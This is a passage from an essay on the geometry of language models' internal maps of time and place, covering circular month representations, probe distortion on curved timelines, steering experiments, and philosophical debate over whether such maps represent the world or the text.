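A theory of where these maps come from helps to separate their natural shape from errors. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape from how often words occur near one another. Let $P_i$ be the probability of word $i$, and $P_{ij}$ the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. Algorithms that produce word embeddings choose a vector $w_i$ for each word so that, approximately,

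$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

The score $M_{ij}$ is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict and negative if they do so less often. Karkada and colleagues assume that for words on a shared scale, such as months or years, the score depends only on how far apart they are:

$$M_{ij} = C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

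January and March then have the same score as June and August. This property is called translation symmetry, because moving both words along the scale by the same amount doesn't change their score.

The four seasons show why cyclic time gives a circle. Suppose each season has a similarity score of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite season. If these scores are dot products between vectors, each vector has length 1, neighbours are at right angles and opposite seasons point in opposite directions. The four seasons must then be equally spaced points on a circle.

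For the 12 months, each row of the table of scores is the row above shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation (the eigenvectors) in such a table are always sine and cosine waves. Embeddings give most weight to the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. Here those are the slowest waves, a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle a year. Plotting one against the other gives a circle, and faster waves, which have smaller amplitudes, add ripples to it.

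Historical time doesn't wrap round. If the score halves with each step across three equally spaced years, it is 1 for a year with itself, 1/2 for neighbours and 1/4 for the two ends. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2M_{ij}$, where $M_{ij}$ is their score. Neighbouring years are therefore 1 apart, and the two ends are $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$ apart. On a straight line the ends would be 2 apart, so the timeline must bend. Karkada and colleagues derive the full curve for scores that fall off exponentially, which is an open arc, again with ripples.

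Places vary in two dimensions, so the same reasoning implies that their representations form a curved sheet in activation space. American states are not evenly spaced, so the researchers calculated the predicted patterns numerically. The strongest patterns vary slowly across the country.

The predictions largely matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The proof covers only word embeddings, so the match with language models is an empirical finding. The months still formed a circle when the researchers removed all the information about which months occur together, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season.

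Some departures from the predicted shape have identifiable causes. The curve for Wikipedia has kinks at the years of the two world wars, because so many articles discuss them that the score no longer depends on distance alone. In the word embeddings, "May" is out of place because it is also a verb. Gemma splits years into separate digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations. If later layers failed to distinguish these years as a result, the model would make mistakes about dates. A smooth bend in the timeline need not cause such mistakes.

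### Reading a curved timeline with a straight line

A smooth bend can still mislead a researcher. Suppose a network places the years 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 at equal intervals along a quarter of a circle with a radius of 1. Measured from the middle year, their angles are −45°, −22.5°, 0°, 22.5° and 45°. A researcher projects them onto a straight line that runs in the direction of the curve at its midpoint. Each year then falls at the sine of its angle:

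| Year | 1900 | 1925 | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | −45° | −22.5° | 0° | 22.5° | 45° |
| Position on the line | −0.71 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

The two middle intervals are about 0.38 long and the two end intervals about 0.32, so the end intervals look about 15% shorter. A researcher might conclude that the network compresses the beginning and end of the century, though it spaces all five years equally. Measuring angles instead of lengths would remove the distortion.

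A high $R^2$ doesn't rule out distortion. If the researcher scales the line to fit the true dates as closely as possible, the readings are about 1901, 1923, 1950, 1977 and 1999, with an $R^2$ of 0.999.

The curve causes more error when dates are missing from the probe's training data. A linear probe that uses both dimensions of the quarter circle can fit 1900, 1925 and 1950 exactly, but it will then place 1975 at 1971 and 2000 at 1985. This may partly explain why probes fail on periods beyond their training data. In Barenholtz's tests on Llama-2-7B, when the training data included deaths before 1600 and after 1814 but none in between, the median error for the missing period was 97 years. When the training data included only deaths before 1815, the median error for deaths from 1815 onwards was 337 years. Feuerstein and colleagues found that their method could order dates between its reference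 points but not beyond them. They infer that the models learn only a local ordering of time, but a curved timeline read along a straight line would give a similar result.

Real probes can use many more than two dimensions. According to Karkada and colleagues, each additional wave lets a linear probe correct more of the distortion, so the effect on dates within the training range may be well below 15%.

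The right way to measure distance between activations depends on how the network uses them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with simple sums about weekdays, months, letters and ages. For ages, distance along the curve of activations had a correlation of 0.999 with differences in the model's outputs, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance. For weekdays, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.89. When the researchers moved the activations from one weekday to another along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in between. When they moved them in a straight line, the answers jumped between days that aren't next to each other. They didn't test historical dates or places, but the results make it risky to assume that the network uses straight-line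 distances.

### Moving a date or a place inside the network

As with game boards, the best evidence that a network uses its map comes from changing it. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2-7B whose connections resembled the directions of their space and time probes. They gave the model prompts such as a song's title and artist followed by "was written in 19", and found that fixing one time neuron at different values could change the decade the model predicted. Switching off one space neuron made the model worse at predicting climate codes, and switching off another made it worse at predicting "Europe" after descriptions of European places.

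This shows that the neurons matter, but a neuron could affect the word "Europe" without the network using any distances or directions. An experiment on birth years comes closer to showing that a network uses an ordered scale. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) changed a model's activations along a "birthyear" direction. As they moved further along it, the model gave progressively later birth years for the philosopher Karl Popper (born 1902), including 1929, 1957 and 1968.

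Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, fitted a curved timeline to Gurnee and Tegmark's data on songs, films and books. Moving Llama-2-7B's activations along this curve pushed the model towards stating a chosen release year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), swapping a one-dimensional part of OLMo2-7B's activations between prompts that mention different years changed the tense the model predicted.

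There is less evidence of this kind for places. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on spatial representations in two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and found effects on next-word prediction and on a task that requires geographical information. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports a more telling experiment on a small transformer that learns tasks about cities. Adding each city's true coordinates to the activations raised the network's score for generalising a newly learned task from 0.17 to 0.90, but the score stayed at 0.17 when the coordinates were shuffled among the cities.

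The shuffled coordinates still gave every city its own consistent label, so the improvement must have come from the match between the map and the cities. This is close to the test that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagined for rats, in which success depends on how well the map resembles the maze. The result shows that a network can exploit an accurate map, but because the researchers supplied the map, it doesn't show whether language models exploit the maps they learn.

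### Why a city might be in the wrong place

Suppose a probe on Llama-2-7B places Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, 1,000 km too far north, an error that would not be unusual for this model. Lusaka is actually about 400 km from Harare in Zimbabwe and 1,500 km from Kigali in Rwanda, but the probe's position for it is about 1,300 km from Harare and 500 km from Kigali.

The probe may misrepresent the network. Barenholtz's result for positions within countries shows that a probe can miss information about place that the activations contain. A probe may also read a direction that the network barely uses, and *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that linear probes often do. Restricting the probes to directions with more effect on the output improved the median steering result by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and made the probes only 3% less accurate at detecting concepts.

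The model may have read too little about Lusaka to place it. According to *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), models did worse on geographical tasks in Africa, South America and other parts of the Global South, by as much as 50% in some cases, probably because most of their training text is about the West. In Barenholtz's data, the $R^2$ for Llama-2-7B was about 0.9 for places with vectors in a Wikipedia-based collection and about 0.7 for those without, which are probably more obscure. The robustness that Karkada and colleagues found doesn't extend to such places. The months kept their circle because thousands of other words carry information about the seasons, but a rarely mentioned city has few such connections.

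Another possible cause is the geometry that training favours. If the internal map of Africa bends and the probe reads it along a straight line, Lusaka's neighbours should be displaced in a similar way, as the end years were on the quarter circle. The map's shape can also depend on the task the network learned. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained networks on seven geometric tasks using the same 5,075 city coordinates, and different tasks produced maps with different shapes. Researchers therefore can't assume that an accurate internal map will look like the one in an atlas.

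Finally, the network may represent Lusaka as being too far north and act on this. The model should then say that Lusaka is closer to Kigali than to Harare, and make other mistakes that fit the same false position. Each explanation predicts a different set of results:

| Explanation | Other ways of reading the map | Answers about distances | Effect of moving Lusaka 1,000 km south inside the network |
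|---|---|---|---|
| Probe error | Lusaka is in the right place | Correct | Makes correct answers wrong |
| Too little text | Readings disagree | Inconsistent | May help, by supplying a position |
| Curved geometry | A curved reading corrects Lusaka and its neighbours | Correct | Makes correct answers wrong |
| False placement | Lusaka is in the same wrong place | Wrong in ways that fit the false position | Corrects the answers |

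These explanations can overlap. If little training text mentions Lusaka, the network might have no definite position for it, or might falsely place it near the middle of Africa. Curved geometry matters mainly because it can cause probe errors, but the overlap between 1735 and 1835 in Gemma shows how geometry could also make the network confuse two things. So a city's rarity in the training text does not show whether the network misrepresents it.

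The model's answers are the easiest of these results to obtain, but they can mislead. A model might correctly answer that Lusaka is near Harare because its training data mentioned that Zambia borders Zimbabwe, even if Lusaka is in the wrong place on its internal map. Researchers should therefore ask questions that no text is likely to have answered, such as which of two distant small towns is closer to Lusaka. Barenholtz similarly recommends cases in which the described location conflicts with what the names suggest. For example, a prompt could describe an invented Zambian town with a Polish name. If the network placed the town in Poland, it would be relying on the name rather than the location given in the prompt.

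The strongest test would be to shift the model's representation of Lusaka along directions known to affect its answers about other cities. If this corrected several wrong answers about Lusaka at once, and an equally large shift in a random direction did not, the false position would explain the mistakes. The studies of Llama-2's map report errors over thousands of places, but they don't compare each city's position on the map with the model's answers about it. They therefore show that the readings are often wrong, but not how often the model itself represents a city in the wrong place.

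## The out-of-date capital and whether the target is the world or the text

If we call Lusaka's position on a language model's internal map false, we assume that the map is supposed to match Africa. But the model learned from text, so if most writers had put Lusaka in the wrong place, a map with the same mistake might be an accurate record of what they wrote.

Williams separates these possibilities with a thought experiment. Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but nobody retrains the language model, so it still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people would complete the sentence the same way. The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but it is as good as before if its task is to predict the most likely next word.

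### One structure and two correspondences

The same choice affects what we should say about the structure behind the answer. Williams draws on an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in which language models seemed to get from a country to its capital by adding a particular vector to their activations. The researchers took the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it to activations for other countries. For China, it pushed the output towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that a network might obtain such a vector by comparing its activations for France and Paris.

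Call the vector $v$. In this network, the internal relation $R'$ holds between the activations $a$ for a country and $b$ for a city when

$$b \approx a + v$$

Suppose the mapping $f$ assigns real countries and cities to these activations, and the external relation $R$ is "has as its capital". The correspondence held for Poland before the move but fails afterwards, because $R'$ still links Poland to Warsaw. But $f$ could instead assign the *words* "Poland" and "Warsaw", and $R$ could link a country's name to the word people are most likely to write after "the capital city of [country] is". This correspondence holds both before and after the move. So the same activations either misrepresent Poland or accurately represent how people write about it.

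### What training rewards

Williams uses the network's training to choose between the two tasks, following Shea's view that what counts as success depends on which outcomes stabilised the behaviour. For example, a frog that snaps up something inedible has failed, since the habit of snapping at small dark things persisted because some of them were nutritious.

Language models first learn to predict the next token, as Othello-GPT did. This stage, called *pre-training*, favours the most likely completion even if it is false. Williams concludes that the task of a model with only this training is to produce probable text, so "Warsaw" is still a success.

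Developers then fine-tune most chatbots, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so an answer can now rank lower because it is false. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its scores guide the chatbot's further training. Williams concludes that models trained this way can acquire the task of giving true answers, and "Warsaw" is then an error even though most people would give the same answer.

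### The task and the structure behind it

Identifying the task of the whole network doesn't settle what a structure inside it represents. Williams points out that a network trained only to predict text could represent the real capitals as an intermediate step. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capital and adjust its prediction away from the truth. A fine-tuned network, on the other hand, could answer from word statistics, which usually agree with the facts. That leaves four possibilities after the move:

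| What the internal structure tracks | Network trained only to predict text | Network fine-tuned to give true answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real capitals | False structure, successful answer | False structure, wrong answer |
| What people write about capitals | Accurate structure, successful answer | Accurate structure, wrong answer |

A network can therefore misrepresent Poland and predict well because of it. Changing its internal capital to Kraków might even make its predictions worse.

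To find out what a structure tracks, Williams proposes adjusting a layer's geometry to fit either the world or the word statistics more closely, and comparing the effects on the network's success. This requires cases where the two differ. For example, texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A network that had only been pre-trained would count as more successful if it produced more probable text, and one fine-tuned for truth if it gave truer answers.

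Chen and colleagues' experiment on DeBERTa and GPT-Neo comes close to this. Pushing the activations away from a city's true coordinates made the models much worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped only a little. Williams has reservations because the experiment measured success by whether the answers were true, although neither model had been trained on human feedback, and because it didn't test whether a closer fit to word statistics would have mattered more.

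Williams's test has a gap, because a network could mirror patterns in text other than co-occurrence. Writers may mention Sydney more often, but when they name the capital of Australia they mostly write "Canberra". A structure that matched what writers say about capitals would predict better than one based on co-occurrence, and the network wouldn't need to track the world. A better fit to the real capitals could therefore improve the network's predictions even if the network was mirroring text.

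### Whether training can select for facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, are more confident that training on text can give internal states content about the world. They require that a state carry information about something in the world, and that selection or learning have favoured the state because it carries that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet because the text is written by people who deal with the world, and so carries information about it. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

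For the second condition, they imagine judges who compare pairs of answers only on truthfulness, and a training program that makes the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that help produce true answers survive because of the information they carry, and so acquire the function of tracking facts. A model can have such states and still get some facts wrong. On this account, a fine-tuned model that answers "Warsaw" after the capital has moved misrepresents Poland, at least if its training emphasised accuracy on subjects of this kind.

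Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should make the difference between having content and lacking it, since it isn't what makes language models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content has little to do with being impressive, since simple organisms have internal states with content. They add that fine-tuning can introduce a new standard of correctness even if it adds little to a model's abilities. The reply seems right, though it leaves open what the new standard is.

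Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that pre-training may sometimes be enough. Many sentences depend on which city is Poland's capital, so a network can predict them more efficiently by storing that fact once than by memorising the sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT's internal board. They expect this to happen only in limited domains, and in a later blog post they describe the argument as more tentative than the one from fine-tuning. The caution is justified because what people write about Poland's capital depends on what they believe the capital to be, whereas in random Othello games the board itself determines which moves can appear in the list. A network could therefore predict people's sentences about the capital just as efficiently by storing that belief.

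Surprisingly, their account can make the diagnosis of an error depend on how the network was trained. Suppose one network is pre-trained and then fine-tuned, while another is only pre-trained but by chance ends up with exactly the same settings. The two would give the same answers and respond identically to every probe and intervention. But Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that any states that got their content from fine-tuning in the first network would lack that content in the second. The answer "Warsaw" could then come from a misrepresentation of Poland in one network and not in the other, and we could tell the two apart only by their training records.

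### Facts or beliefs about them

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes that fine-tuning selects for facts. It argues that language models have trouble meeting the condition about selection history. Its conclusion is that the activations of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express these in text and in their ratings of answers. If so, a fine-tuned model's "Warsaw" accurately reflects what people believe until they hear about Kraków. (The paper adds that a system need not represent the world itself in order to understand things.)

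Cojocariu (2026) raises a similar objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, arguing that a language model gets its connection to the world from the people who rate its answers. Theories that derive content from selection became credible as accounts of animals that find food and escape danger, and Cojocariu thinks they are no longer convincing when selection rewards only adequate language.

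If the frog swallows something inedible, it gets no food, whatever anyone believes, but a language model gets its full reward for a false answer as long as the raters believe it. If developers fine-tuned the model again shortly after the capital moved, with raters who hadn't heard the news, training would reinforce "Warsaw" and penalise "Kraków".

This is a good reason to think that the target is what people believe, at least for questions that raters answer from memory. It is weaker when raters look things up, because they can then reject an answer they would otherwise have accepted. The target may therefore differ between subjects within the same model, depending on how the raters judged answers.

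### A model of appropriate text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats a language model like a city map, as something people use to learn about something else. What a map represents depends on the norms for using it. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, but that doesn't make it a bad map of Brussels. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate text, which its makers define by selecting the training data and fine-tuning the model.

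Ruyant gives three reasons why a language model doesn't represent the world directly. Many tokens are fragments of words, such as the "und", "es" and "ired" that make up "undesired" in some models, and these fragments stand for nothing in the world. Developers train the models on text, not on measurements of the world. Developers also call the models "models of language".

These reasons are weak arguments against internal maps. A network can combine the fragments of a city's name in its early layers, and Gurnee and Tegmark read coordinates from the activations for the name's last token. The second reason would also imply that Othello-GPT represents only lists of moves, although editing its internal board changes its predictions as if the discs had changed. But Ruyant is asking what people can properly use the whole model to learn about. A model could represent appropriate text in that sense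 and still contain structures that represent cities.

Ruyant concludes that a language model's tendency to make things up isn't a defect, because its makers didn't design it to be accurate about the world. A model can still misrepresent the class of text its makers intended, for example if they want harmless answers and it produces harmful ones. Ruyant includes factual constraints among those that define appropriate text, so if the makers want answers that name current capitals, "Warsaw" misrepresents the intended class, though it still doesn't misrepresent Poland.

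### A city that was never where the texts put it

Now suppose that most texts wrongly describe Lusaka as close to Kigali, that most people believe them, and that a network's internal map puts the city 1,000 km too far north as a result. Only Williams discusses the Warsaw example, so most of these verdicts are implications of the positions:

| Position | "Warsaw" after the move | Lusaka too far north |
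|---|---|---|
| Williams, pre-training only | Successful prediction | Successful if it helps to predict what people write |
| Williams, with human feedback | Wrong answer | Leads to wrong answers |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, pre-training only | False only if training selected for tracking capitals | False only if training selected for tracking positions |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, fine-tuned for accuracy | Misrepresents Poland | Misrepresents Lusaka |
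| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, pre-training only | Accurate if it matches co-occurrence statistics | Accurate if it matches co-occurrence statistics |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, fine-tuned | Matches what most people believe | Matches what most people believe |
| Ruyant | Wrong only if the makers' standard requires current facts | Wrong only if the makers' standard requires true locations |

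For Williams, the verdicts concern the network's success at its task. Whether the map itself is false depends on which correspondence the network exploits.

Warsaw was the capital during training, so training could have favoured the link between Poland and Warsaw because it was correct. The network's position for Lusaka was never correct, so training can't have favoured it for carrying true information about Lusaka's location. This raises a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière. The best reply is that the function belongs to the map as a whole. If distances and directions on the map helped the network because they were roughly right for thousands of other cities, they are supposed to show where Lusaka is too. The reply wouldn't work if the texts had misplaced most cities, because the map would then have no history of matching the world.

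The Lusaka example also suggests a way around the gap in Williams's test, because a city's location affects text in more than one way. Writers who are wrong about where Lusaka is could still report correct flight times, which depend on the real distances. Suppose a researcher moved Lusaka to its true position on the internal map of a network trained only to predict text, and the network became better at predicting flight times but worse at predicting what writers say about the city's location. The map's fit with the world would then explain part of the network's success, and we could reasonably say that the map had misrepresented Lusaka. If the predictions of flight times didn't improve, the network might have learned those times separately, and the result wouldn't be evidence that the map represents the world rather than the text.
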